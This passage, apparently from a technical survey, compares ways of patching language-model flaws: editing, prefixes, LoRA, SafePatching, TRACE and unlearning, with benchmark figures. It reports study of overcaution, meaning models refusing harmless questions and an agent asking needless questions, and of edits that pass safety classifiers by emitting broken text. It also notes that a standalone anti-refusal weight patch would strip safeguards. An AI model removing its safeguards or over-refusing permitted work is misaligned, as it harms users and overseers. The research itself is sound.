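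ToxEdit is Lu and colleagues' own method, so they had a reason to look for faults in DINM. ToxEdit keeps the original matrix and adds an edited copy. A small classifier uses the model's internal vector for each prompt to send only harmful prompts through the copy. When the researchers removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the copy, defence generalization rose slightly to 99.3 percent, but similarity on harmless requests fell to 6.7. This suggests that the classifier did almost all the work of preserving the model's answers to harmless requests, and that the edit itself was about as destructive as DINM's. The researchers trained the classifier on prompts from SafeEdit, so its accuracy on real users' messages is unknown.

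### When broken text counts as safe

Most safety classifiers check a reply for harmful content but not for coherence, so an edit that breaks the model can get an excellent safety score.

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ProFS, an editing method aimed at abusive language. ProFS compares a model's vectors for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most, and removes those directions from the output of MLP matrices in the upper layers. On GPT-2 medium, ProFS reduced toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 percent, while DPO trained on 2,000 pairs reduced it to 36.4 percent. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and barely changed with DPO. In four larger models, both methods kept general capability within about a point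 of the original.

ProFS includes a step that protects a direction linked to common words such as "the" and "and". When Uppaal and colleagues left this step out, toxicity fell to 9.9 percent, lower than any working method in their comparison. But perplexity tripled to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so low toxicity alone doesn't show that a patch works.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, studied how often this happens with DINM. They tested it on six models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Ministral, Qwen2 and Qwen3. They also tested the fine-tuning editor FT-M. They used a language model to judge whether replies were safe and a separate detector to flag extreme repetition, meaning replies that consisted mostly of one token, repeated the same phrases throughout, or ended in a loop.

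In the first experiment, the researchers applied DINM to 50 SafeEdit items, one edit at a time. It eliminated nearly all unsafe replies, but Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral then produced almost nothing except repeated text, such as the word "car" over and over. The researchers call this failure pseudo-detoxification. Only Qwen2 gave safe replies without noticeable repetition, and it too became repetitive when edited with FT-M.

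Counting repetitive replies as failures, along with unsafe ones, can change whether an edit looks like an improvement. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe replies to 40 of 50 attacks before an edit. After the edit, only 2 replies are unsafe, but another 43 just repeat a single word. The share of replies the safety classifier rates as safe rises from 20 to 96 percent, even though total failures rise from 40 to 45.

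The first experiment used the same learning rate for all six models, which put some at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had used that rate for Llama 2 but one fifty times smaller for Mistral. Dong and colleagues therefore also tried five learning rates with between 1 and 15 steps. Gentle edits produced less repetition but left many unsafe replies, while strong edits removed the unsafe replies but badly degraded the text. Every model showed this trade-off except Qwen2 edited with DINM. For the remaining experiments, the researchers chose each model's settings by the combined count of failures.

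The combined count gives every failure the same weight, although some are worse than others. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an edited model refuses to help sell stolen art, gives a sensible reason, and then repeats one sentence several times. That reply is clumsy but much better than instructions for selling the art. A missing stop token might explain some of these loops, as it did when FT-M corrected facts, but it wouldn't explain a reply made up only of the word "car". The detector also misses nonsense that doesn't repeat. Reporting unsafe, repetitive and useful replies separately would be more informative than either total.

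### Several edits and several languages

A vendor will usually have more than one harmful reply to fix. Dong and colleagues applied DINM to ten SafeEdit items one after another, testing the model on all ten after each edit. The number of failures fell steadily only on Llama 2. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 began producing highly repetitive text. Ministral still produced normal text, but its edits interfered with one another and unsafe replies increased. Qwen2 improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits.

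These results are rough because they come from only ten items in a single random order. The procedure also finishes each edit before starting the next, which Yang, Tang and colleagues had shown to be a bad way to fine-tune on facts. Repeated passes over all ten attacks might work better, but Dong and colleagues did not try this. In the DELMAN study, four successive edits on Llama 2 each made attacks less successful without undoing earlier gains. Dong and colleagues' result for Llama 2 was similar, so this doesn't show that DELMAN's edits would accumulate safely on the models where DINM failed.

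Dong and colleagues also translated 100 attacks from English into eight languages: Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When they edited and tested in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2 worked consistently. On other models, DINM did much worse, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made a model less safe. When they edited in English and tested in the other languages, most models again showed little benefit, and Qwen2 was the main exception.

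Dong and colleagues had two people check some of Qwen2's replies. Of 100 Chinese attacks, 90 drew an unsafe reply before editing. That number fell to 3 after a DINM edit in Chinese and to 2 after one in English. With FT-M, it fell to 82 after a Chinese edit and to 41 after an English one, which is odd because they report little evidence that FT-M's effects transfer between languages. These figures count only unsafe replies, so repetition could account for part of the drop. The human check covered English and Chinese, where the automatic judge agreed with people at least 95 percent of the time. It did not cover Bengali or Hindi, where the results were among the worst.

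### Safety training under the same measure

Dong and colleagues show that DINM's high safety scores are unreliable on most of the models tested, which weakens the SafeEdit result that a single edit rivals DPO. But SafeEdit's scores for safety training came from the same kind of classifier, so they could be inflated too. Dong and colleagues compared two editors and did not run full safety training, so their study can't establish whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO would have fewer failures than the editors.

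On Llama 2, fluency fell from 6.16 to 3.27 after supervised fine-tuning and to 3.59 after DPO, while DINM's average stayed at 6.16. Low fluency could mean that the trained models were looping, or that they gave nearly the same short refusal every time, which would be acceptable for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' scores aren't enough to tell which happened.

To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same models either a DINM edit or a full round of safety training that includes ordinary requests. They would then have to sort the replies to harmful and harmless prompts into useful answers, refusals, unsafe replies and broken text. For the insulting assistant, they would also need a different measure of success, because SafeEdit scores a refusal as a success, and a rude user with a reasonable question should still get an answer.

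## Trials of prompts, learned prefixes and LoRA on the same flaw

A one-sentence instruction accounted for half of DINM's gain on Mistral, so a developer should test how much an instruction helps before changing any weights. Results from separate papers are a poor guide to this because their models, training data and scoring differ. Two studies each test several kinds of patch on a single flaw: toxic text in one, and an agent that asks needless questions in the other.

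### Toxic text from Llama 2

Producing toxic text is close to the insulting assistant's flaw. Arif and colleagues tested the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 120 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. The model continued each prompt 25 times, and an automatic classifier scored every continuation. A prompt counts towards the toxic rate if at least one of its continuations is toxic. This measure is strict, because 53 percent of prompts would count even if each continuation independently had a 3 percent chance of being toxic.

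The researchers trained their fifty-vector prefix on text from a version of Llama 2 that others had detoxified. Without a patch, the toxic rate was 99.2 percent. The instruction "Generate safe responses" lowered it to 83.1 percent, and the prefix lowered it to 12.5 percent. The detoxified model scored 46.7 percent. The prefix did better than the model it was meant to imitate, probably because the DPO stage used only the least toxic of that model's 25 replies to each prompt as the preferred example.

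The instruction was unlikely to work in this test because this version of Llama 2 had been trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. Instructions had a larger effect in another experiment, which measured how often three models trained to follow instructions complied with harmful requests. A short instruction cut the share of unsafe replies from 68 to 28 percent on Llama 3, from 68 to 40 percent on Gemma 2, and from 70 to 57 percent on Mistral.

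The prefix cut it to zero on all three models. This is hard to interpret because a model that refuses everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues did not check whether the patched models still answered harmless requests. On each model, perplexity with the prefix matched that of the safer model to four decimal places, which would be surprising unless both gave the same stock refusals.

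For toxic text, the researchers also trained LoRA adapters on the same examples in the same two stages. The toxicity figures below are averages, across all prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's continuations. Llama 2 started at about 0.78.

| Patch | Trained weights | Toxicity after patching | Reduction | Training time | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 0.21 | 73.1% | 2.32 hours | 24.0% |
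| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 69.2% | 2.00 hours | 22.5% |
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 69.2% | 1.70 hours | 2.5% |

Rank-16 LoRA removed slightly more toxicity than the prefix, but it trained about 200 times as many weights. The gap of 0.03 is small compared with the effect of changing the prefix's settings. Doubling the prefix to 100 vectors lowered toxicity to about 0.14, and changing one DPO setting lowered it to about 0.12 with a modest loss of fluency. LoRA might also improve with tuning, so the comparison doesn't establish which method can remove more toxicity.

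The rank-1 LoRA worked as well as the prefix and would take up about as much space, which weakens the case for the prefix as a small download. The prefix's file is 4.71 megabytes, and the LoRA's 2.5 million weights would need about 5 megabytes at two bytes each.

The prefix leaves every weight unchanged, but it can still harm a model's other abilities. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, it lowered scores on the MMLU exam by less than a point. On Aya-23, a multilingual model, it cut the toxic rate from 88.3 to 1.7 percent, but the MMLU score fell from 49.4 to 44.0 percent. Accuracy on Aya-23's computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 percent.

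Another prefix, meant to reduce gender bias, shows how a good score can hide a loss of useful behaviour. On the chat model Vicuna, it cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 31 percent to zero. The appendix gives two example prompts, about a friend who likes the colour grey and a friend who likes collecting. With the prefix, Vicuna continued both with the same sentences about someone "very social and outgoing". Two examples can't show how common such repetition was, but a measure that only counts gendered words would not detect it.

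### LoRA's running cost after merging

Arif and colleagues present the prefix's small effect on running time as one of its main advantages over LoRA. The 24 percent increase they report for LoRA makes sense if its added matrices are kept separate from the original weights, because the model then computes Wx + BAx for every adapted matrix. Rank 1 has a sixteenth as many trained weights as rank 16 but adds almost as much time, 22.5 percent. So most of the extra time probably comes from the overhead of running more steps in each layer, not from the arithmetic in those steps.

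A developer can avoid those steps by adding BA to W before running the model. The merged matrix is the same size as W, so the model does as much arithmetic per token as before the patch. The overhead should therefore disappear, though Arif and colleagues don't report measuring a merged LoRA.

Merging can't remove the prefix's overhead, because the prefix puts fifty vectors in front of every request and the model's attention has to process them each time. A merged LoRA would therefore have slightly less overhead when running, at zero percent against the prefix's 2.5 percent.

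Merging doesn't have to make the download larger either. A vendor can send the small LoRA file, and the customer can merge it locally and keep the file to subtract it later. A provider that serves many customers from one shared copy of the weights, with a different LoRA for each, still has to keep the LoRAs separate from the weights, and might have a good reason to prefer prefixes.

### Combining several prefixes

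A vendor that fixes toxic text may later have to fix gender bias too. Arif and colleagues tried several ways of applying both fixes to Llama 2. With the toxicity prefix alone, the toxic rate was 43 percent in this experiment but 12.5 percent in their main results, so the figures below are comparable only with one another.

| Patch on Llama 2 | Toxic rate (%) | Sentences with gendered words (%) |
|---|---|---|
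| None | 100 | 66 |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43 | 70 |
| Average of the toxicity and bias prefixes | 100 | 60 |
| Toxicity prefix kept fixed, with a new bias prefix beside it | 83 | 15 |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58 | 9 |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then on a mixture of both | 58 | 3 |

Averaging the two prefixes destroyed both fixes. The researchers had started them from different sentences and trained them separately, so vectors at the same position in the two prefixes have no particular relation to each other, and averaging them produces a new, untrained series of vectors.

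Training a single prefix on both flaws in turn worked best, but the toxic rate still rose from 43 to 58 percent. Arif and colleagues recommend mixing toxicity examples into the bias training to reduce forgetting. The mixture produced more fluent text with fewer gendered words, but the toxic rate was 58 percent with or without it.

Adding a third fix, for harmful requests, made the forgetting worse. The toxic rate reached 85 percent when the researchers trained one prefix on all three flaws in turn, and 93 percent when they placed three prefixes side by side. These two versions gave safe replies to 94 and 100 percent of harmful requests, respectively. Averaging the three prefixes gave only 8 percent safe replies, compared with 10 percent for the unpatched model. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that simply placing prefixes side by side combines their effects.

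The bias prefix alone lowered the toxic rate to zero, but the researchers rightly discount this result because the text had become highly repetitive.

### Patches that add weight differences

Patches made from weight differences are easier to combine. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, tried to fix two opposite flaws in chat models. The models gave harmful answers under attack, and they refused harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, how to stop a computer program). The method, SafePatching, has four steps:

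1. Train one copy of the model to make harmful answers less probable.
2. Train another copy to make the same harmful answers more probable, so that it stops refusing.
3. Subtract the original weights from each copy. This gives a safety patch and a patch against refusals.
4. Keep about 30 percent of the entries in each patch, with priority for those that matter to one patch but not to the other, then scale both patches and add them to the original weights.

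These results are for the chat version of Llama 2. The attacks used harmful requests that did not appear in training, and the refusals are to questions from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions written to provoke needless refusals. The last column gives MT-Bench's conversation score out of 10.

| Version | Successful attacks (%) | Needless refusals (%) | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 21.0 | 8.0 | 6.01 |
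| Safety patch only | 7.0 | 10.7 | 5.88 |
| Patch against refusals only | 86.0 | 0.0 | 5.76 |
| Plain average of the two | 14.0 | 9.7 | 6.03 |
| Scaled sum of the two | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.08 |
| SafePatching | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.14 |

Even the plain average kept part of the safety patch's effect, unlike the average of two prefixes. Both weight differences change the same numbers from the same starting point, so half of a change can still have part of its effect. The scaled sum stopped as many attacks as SafePatching did, so the choice of entries in step 4 mainly reduced needless refusals, by about ten of the 250 questions.

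The patch against refusals is dangerous on its own because it raised the success rate of attacks from 21 to 86 percent. A vendor could ship the two patches added together, but publishing them as separate files would give anyone a ready-made way to remove the model's safeguards.

Zhao and colleagues also applied SafePatching three times in a row, for three kinds of harm. Averaged over the three stages, unsafe replies fell from 24.8 to 8.4 percent and needless refusals from 8 to 4.3 percent, while the conversation score hardly changed. An unlearning method called NPO eliminated unsafe replies in the same test but refused 99.5 percent of harmless questions. Arif and colleagues give no comparable figure for their prefixes.

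Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which can make it stop refusing harmful requests. Weight differences can also repair this damage. Earlier methods such as RESTA train a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model, subtract its weights from the original's, and add the difference to the customer's model. The company must choose how strongly to apply the difference.

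In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that no single patch strength suited every customer. As they strengthened RESTA's patch, the share of safe replies from a model trained on harmful data rose from 10.5 to 74.4 percent. Another customer's harmless model was trained to summarize conversations, and its score on that task fell from 50.4 to 6.3 percent over the same range.

TRACE replaces the subtracted patch with an added LoRA, trained to work at many degrees of damage. The developer alternates between two steps. The first switches the LoRA off and trains the model's weights a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. The second freezes those weights and trains only the LoRA, so that the damaged model refuses harmful requests and still performs ordinary tasks. The developer then adds the same LoRA to every customer's model.

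Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, a more recent model with nine billion weights. After training on purely harmful data, the unprotected models gave safe replies to 2 to 18 percent of harmful requests. With TRACE, they did so for all of them in all six tests. When customers mixed harmful data with an ordinary task, the rate of safe replies with TRACE was at least 94 percent, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of the unprotected model's.

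The task scores show that TRACE doesn't work by refusing everything. They don't measure how the models treat harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which SafePatching's tests cover. Li and colleagues leave such borderline cases and attackers who adapt to the patch to future work.

### An agent that asks needless questions

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write replies. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave agents one-line requests, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", each with a list of three items. The agent had to act on one item or ask one question. Every request came in two versions with identical wording. In one, only one item fitted the request, so the agent didn't need to ask. In the other, the request was ambiguous and the agent should ask.

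Four of the five models studied asked a question in 84 to 90 percent of the clear cases, where none was needed, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36 percent. This flaw is minor compared with abuse, but a patch for it can overcorrect in the same way, by stopping legitimate questions along with needless ones. The ambiguous cases, where a question is legitimate, test for this directly.

A fixed rule, standing in for a human supervisor, identified each needless question and supplied the correct action. The researchers trained two LoRA additions for each model on these corrections and on the model's own replies in cases where nothing was wrong. Both used the same training data and settings, but one could change every layer, while the other could change only the layers that seemed to control the decision to ask. On Qwen2.5, the restricted LoRA covered 8 of 36 layers and had 3.3 million trained weights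 instead of 15 million.

To choose those layers, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would ask, using its internal vector just before it replied. This gave them a direction from "ask" to "act". Moving the vector along that direction at the best layer in each model turned 72 to 100 percent of needless questions into actions, while random directions changed at most one case in 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the classifier's direction, because the random directions were tested only with a milder version of the procedure. With that version, the classifier's direction changed 12 to 20 percent of cases on four models and 75 percent on Phi-4.

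Before evaluating the LoRAs, the researchers wrote down four conditions that each had to meet:

- The supervisor has to correct the agent at most half as often as before.
- The supervisor's total burden falls by at least half.
- The agent asks at most ten fewer legitimate questions in about 100 ambiguous cases.
- The score on a 50-question test of general capability falls by at most five points.

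They recorded these conditions only in their own notes, not with an outside body, so readers have to take their word for the order of events. They repeated the whole comparison three times on every model except Gemma 2.

| Model | LoRA in chosen layers: runs passed | Main failure | LoRA in all layers: runs passed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 3 of 3 | None | 0 of 3 | Lost 11 to 14 legitimate questions |
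| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0 of 1 | Never asked a question | 1 of 1 | None |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 0 of 3 | Lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions | 3 of 3 | None |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 0 of 3 | Lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions | 2 of 3 | Lost 15 legitimate questions in one run |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 1 of 3 | Burden fell too little in two runs | 3 of 3 | None |

The LoRA in the chosen layers was a clear improvement only on Qwen, where it cut the supervisor's burden by 84 to 86 percent without lowering the capability score. The all-layer LoRA cut the burden by a similar amount but lost too many legitimate questions. It also introduced a new flaw. In 9 to 15 of every 100 cases, the agent repeated a question that the user had already answered.

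The results for lost questions on Qwen are closer than three passes against three failures suggests. The all-layer LoRA lost 11, 12 and 14 questions, against a limit of ten. The LoRA passed both of two further runs with the chosen layers, once exactly at the limit. The failures on Gemma and Nemo were far beyond any reasonable limit, because the LoRA had mostly taught those agents to stop asking.

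Phi-4's mixed result owes something to the way Zavattari and colleagues measured burden. Their simulated supervisor watches only some cases. With W cases watched and I corrections in N cases, the burden is

```
B = (W + 2I) / N
```

In the first run on Phi-4, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 cases and corrected 10, for a burden of 0.405. After the patch, it corrected only 5 but still watched 48, so the burden fell by 28 percent. Including unwatched cases, failures fell from 28 to 10, so the patch worked better than its failing grade suggests.

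A developer who always chose the all-layer LoRA would have passed 9 of these 13 runs, compared with 4 for the LoRA in the chosen layers. This agrees with Ramnauth and Scassellati, who found that all-layer LoRA was best at keeping a new rule of behaviour within its proper limits. However, Zavattari and colleagues compared their chosen layers with all layers, not with an equally wide group elsewhere in the model. Wang and Veitch showed that only that comparison could show whether finding the right location matters, even on Qwen.

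### Two failed rules for choosing the layers

The researchers tried to predict which LoRA would work better, since with a reliable rule a developer would not have to train both. They first compared two directions in the model's representations, one taken from the classifier and the other from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. The cosine between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. It was 0.12 on Qwen, where the LoRA in the chosen layers did better, and 0.52 on Gemma, where it failed. They proposed that confining the LoRA to chosen layers works when the cosine is low.

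OLMo had the lowest cosine, 0.07, so the rule predicted that the confined LoRA would succeed and the all-layer LoRA would fail. Instead, the confined LoRA failed and the all-layer LoRA succeeded. The researchers then noticed that OLMo's best layer was about halfway up the model, while Qwen's and Gemma's were about four-fifths of the way up. Their new rule was that confining the LoRA fails when the best layer is near the middle.

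Both rules correctly predicted failure on Nemo, so the comparison between them depended on Phi-4. The cosine rule predicted that the LoRA in the chosen layers would pass, and the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run, the LoRA kept enough of these questions but missed the target for burden, so both rules were wrong. The researchers decided against fitting a third rule to the same five models because, with so few, almost any measurement might have separated the successes from the failures by chance.

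A test that varied the number of layers edited offers a partial explanation. On Gemma, a LoRA in three layers couldn't learn the corrections. In 8 to 12 layers, it fit them by learning a crude rule to never ask. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when it covered 18 of the 26 layers. A narrow edit can therefore fit every correction and still be worse than a wide one, because it has learned the wrong rule. On Qwen, 8 of 36 layers were enough to learn the right rule.

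### Instructions, steering and missing context

On Qwen, the researchers also tried telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions. The supervisor's corrections rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66, and from 72 to 82 in three runs of 200 cases. The rise from 65 to 66 is negligible, and the simulated supervisor watches more closely after each failure, which can exaggerate small differences. The results suggest only that this wording didn't help a three-billion-weight model. A better instruction or a larger model might still work.

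Steering, which changes the model's internal vectors while it runs and leaves the weights alone, worked much better. The researchers used one classifier to predict whether the agent was about to ask a question and another to estimate whether the model represented the request as clear. When both were positive, they shifted the vector once towards acting. Corrections fell from 67, 65 and 72 to 9, 0 and 2. Including unwatched cases, failures fell by 74 to 83 percent, and the agent asked only two to four fewer legitimate questions per run.

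In four of the models, the second classifier gave requests that led to needless questions nearly the same "clear" score as requests on which the agent acted. When the researchers moved the model's vector along this classifier's direction on Qwen and Gemma, the agent's decisions hardly changed. Training these models to recognize ambiguity, as a cure for needless questions, would therefore improve something that already worked. Phi-4 was the exception, since its internal scores were much less certain when it asked needlessly.

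A change to the context fixed a related flaw. The researchers had first planned to study agents that received an answer and then asked the same question again, which three models did in 45 to 67 percent of cases. The program that assembled the prompts had left out the agent's earlier question. Once the program included it, the repetition disappeared on both models they tested. Training the weights to stop the repetition would have compensated for a fault in the program, and might have taught the agent never to ask twice, even when it should.

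### From three items to a deployed agent

The researchers kept the task small because they needed to know for certain which requests were clear, and they needed pairs of cases that differed only in that respect. Records of real agents rarely provide either. This control makes the comparison between the two LoRAs convincing on each model. One clear success alongside several clear failures is enough to refute any general claim that confining a patch to the responsible layers makes it safer. In the judgments of a second annotator, who didn't know which cases involved steering, steering cut the need for corrections by 81 percent, close to the simulated supervisor's 87 percent on the same sample.

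The pass rates don't apply to deployed agents. The researchers excluded eight of the 13 model families they considered because the model always asked, never asked or couldn't keep to the reply format. The remaining models are small and always produced their most probable next token, which removes the variation users would normally see. An agent working through dozens of steps could also ask a needless question for reasons that never arise with a list of three items.

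The score also gives all mistakes equal weight. With steering, the agent acted without asking on 8 to 11 ambiguous requests per run, up from 5 to 8. Each of these errors counts the same as a needless question, but a real agent might send a client the wrong draft. Zavattari and colleagues add that someone could write a request that misleads the ambiguity classifier, and steering would then push the agent to act when it should ask.

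## Unwanted knowledge: editing tested against unlearning

When a model has learned a woman's home address, developers have no better answer to replace it with, and unlearning methods differ mainly in how they deal with that. A developer can also use a weight editor for unlearning by making a refusal the new answer. With either approach, it is hard to tell whether the address is still in the weights after the model stops giving it.

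### The main unlearning objectives

The developer needs a forget set of questions or texts whose content the model should forget, and usually a retain set that samples what it should retain. L_forget is the average negative log-probability of the true answers in the forget set, and L_retain is the same quantity for the retain set; ordinary training lowers both.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, raises L_forget:

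```
minimise  −L_forget
```

This makes the address less probable, but the objective has no minimum. Cutting the address's probability from 50 to 5 percent lowers the objective by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and so does cutting it from 0.0005 to 0.00005 percent, though no user would notice the second change. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability down for as long as it runs, and the objective has no term that preserves the rest of the model.

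Gradient difference adds the retain set, with a weight α that the developer chooses. Setting α to zero gives gradient ascent again.

```
minimise  −L_forget + α × L_retain
```

The drift penalty from constrained fine-tuning, measured as a KL divergence on the retain set, can replace the second term.

```
minimise  −L_forget + λ × KL(old model, new model) on the retain set
```

Preference tuning gives the model something to say. The developer uses DPO with a refusal r, such as "I don't know", as the preferred reply and the true answer y as the rejected one. With p for the new model's probabilities and p₀ for the starting model's, the objective is

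```
minimise  −log σ( β × [ log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(y)/p₀(y)) ] )
```

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss approaches zero once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the answer's, so the push to change the model weakens, unlike in gradient ascent. NPO, which led to refusals of almost every harmless question in Zhao and colleagues' tests, uses only the rejected answer, without any refusal text.

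Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal vectors without referring to any answer. Let h(x) be the vector at a chosen layer for a piece of text x, h₀(x) the same vector in the original model, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets its length:

```
minimise  ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖²  +  α × ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²
```

Text about the forgotten subject then produces a meaningless vector, with little information that the later layers can use. Other text produces nearly the same vector as before.

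### A refusal as the new answer

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats editing and unlearning as one problem, with an objective like that of constrained fine-tuning. The task loss measures the distance from a corrected answer in editing and from a neutral answer in unlearning. A developer could therefore use ROME to unlearn the address by applying an edit at the woman's name that makes a refusal the new answer.

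In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editors used this way with four unlearning methods. They took 217 questions about real people and the world, which the models had learned to answer in pretraining, and tried to make each model forget 40 of the answers. The score is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the model's reply. Llama 2 scored 0.82 before unlearning. They repeated the test with questions about invented sales and employment contracts. They fine-tuned the models on the answers until the score reached 1.0, then tried to remove 20 of them.

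An ideal patch would reduce the forget score to zero and leave the retain score unchanged. These are the results for Llama 2.

| Method | Pretrained facts: forget | Pretrained facts: retain | Fine-tuned facts: forget | Fine-tuned facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
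| DPO towards refusal | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

On pretrained facts, AlphaEdit offers the best compromise between removing the targeted answers and keeping the others. Gradient ascent, the KL penalty, ROME and MEMIT removed the 40 targeted answers along with nearly all the others. GRACE kept almost everything, including most of what it was supposed to remove. In the tests on factual errors, it had similarly protected other answers but corrected almost nothing.

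AlphaEdit's lead depends on the model, however. Li and colleagues combine the forget and retain scores as 1 − forget + retain, so a perfect result is 2. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit scored 1.61 and gradient difference 1.32. On Mistral, gradient difference led by 1.52 to 1.40 because its forget score was 0.00, compared with 0.26 for AlphaEdit, although its retain score was also lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.66. When the researchers doubled the forget set to 80 facts on Llama 2, AlphaEdit's lead narrowed to 1.636 against 1.596.

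Joining the questions about those 80 facts into groups of five, with a single refusal for each group, reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16 and raised the combined scores of ROME and MEMIT to 1.622 and 1.632. This method suits unlearning because many questions can share a refusal, whereas corrected facts each need their own answer.

On the fine-tuned contracts, AlphaEdit's retain score fell to 0.25, against 0.80 for gradient difference. Li and colleagues suggest that editors suit pretrained knowledge because they were designed to alter it. The test may also have contributed to the gap, because the contracts all resemble one another, which makes the questions to keep similar to the questions to forget. AlphaEdit normally uses Wikipedia text to estimate what to protect, and that text contains nothing about invented contracts. Gradient difference trains on the retain set itself, which Li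 and colleagues acknowledge may be unfair to methods that don't.

The forget score also doesn't distinguish a refusal from nonsense. AlphaEdit sometimes produced stray words instead of declining to answer. Li and colleagues improved this by having the model write a refusal that mentioned each question's subject before the edit. Twenty people then rated AlphaEdit's replies as more trustworthy and more relevant. WISE's replies became more relevant but slightly less trustworthy.

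*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* also found that editing methods can beat unlearning methods in some settings. But neither kind of method could cover all the knowledge meant to be removed without damaging the model.

### Facts connected to the forgotten one

Luo and colleagues also studied how far a change spreads to connected facts. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. Their questions covered biology, economics, history and physics, and ranged from broad topics to details such as the year of a discovery.

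In open-ended answers, editing wrongly changed connected facts more often than unlearning did (35 percent against 15) and produced more contradictions between the changed fact and related ones (30 percent against 12). Unlearning more often left the old knowledge in place (35 percent, against 20 for editing). The editing figures for all the types of failure add up to more than 100 percent, so the categories evidently overlap.

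In the address example, too wide a change might make the assistant give wrong addresses for the neighbours. Too narrow a change might leave it able to name the woman when somebody asks who lives at that house, which the patch was meant to prevent.

The comparison measures how well the methods update knowledge more than how well they remove it. Luo and colleagues trained even the unlearning method towards a replacement fact, because they argue that people usually want to update knowledge, not erase it. They are also inconsistent about where editing changes knowledge it should leave alone, naming broad topics in their summary but details in their results.

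Their comparison with LoRA is even weaker. After ten training examples, AlphaEdit reached 25 percent accuracy on the updated facts, while LoRA and ReLearn reached 16.7 percent. The questions had four options, so guessing would also give 25 percent, and AlphaEdit's score is no evidence that the model learned the new facts. The lower scores for LoRA and ReLearn may mean that those models still tended to give the old answers.

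### LoRA trained on contradictions

Each negative example used to train the LoRA addition in *LUNE* pairs a question x with an answer y⁻ that contradicts the fact, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". Training makes the contradiction more probable:

```
minimise  −log P(y⁻ | x)
```

This is ordinary fine-tuning on false answers, and it needs no retain set. The researchers tested it on Mistral-7B with RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world facts. The model stopped giving the original answer to 88.5 percent of the target prompts and 79.4 percent of reworded ones, and kept 93.7 percent of its general performance. The corresponding figures were 68.9, 61.0 and 86.1 percent for gradient ascent, and 85.0, 76.1 and 89.5 percent for full fine-tuning on negative examples. The wording of the contradictions strongly affected the results. With loosely related statements, such as "France has many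 important cities", success on the target prompts fell to 65.3 percent.

The evidence on privacy is harder to interpret. On RWKU, the reported accuracy of an attacker who tries to tell whether an item was in the training data falls to 18.8 percent. Random guessing between two equally common cases would be right half the time, and this attacker could be right 81.2 percent of the time by reversing every guess. Unless the cases were very unequal in number, the figure must measure something other than plain accuracy.

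Contradictions also work poorly for the woman's address. One recommended pattern is a direct denial, such as "The capital of France is not Paris". An assistant trained to write that the woman does not live at her real address would disclose that address in every reply. Giving a false address would avoid this, but it might belong to somebody else.

### Suppression that depends on the question

A refusal target specifies only what the model should output. A model that never saw an address can give the same reply as one that stores it but refuses to reveal it, so comparing replies can't distinguish the two. The scores in "Editing as Unlearning" therefore measure suppression, and even a score of zero doesn't show that the knowledge was erased.

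Changing the form of the question often reveals the difference. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the 40 forgotten questions, AlphaEdit's forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while gradient difference's rose from 0.30 to 0.42 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46. The expected answers kept the same wording.

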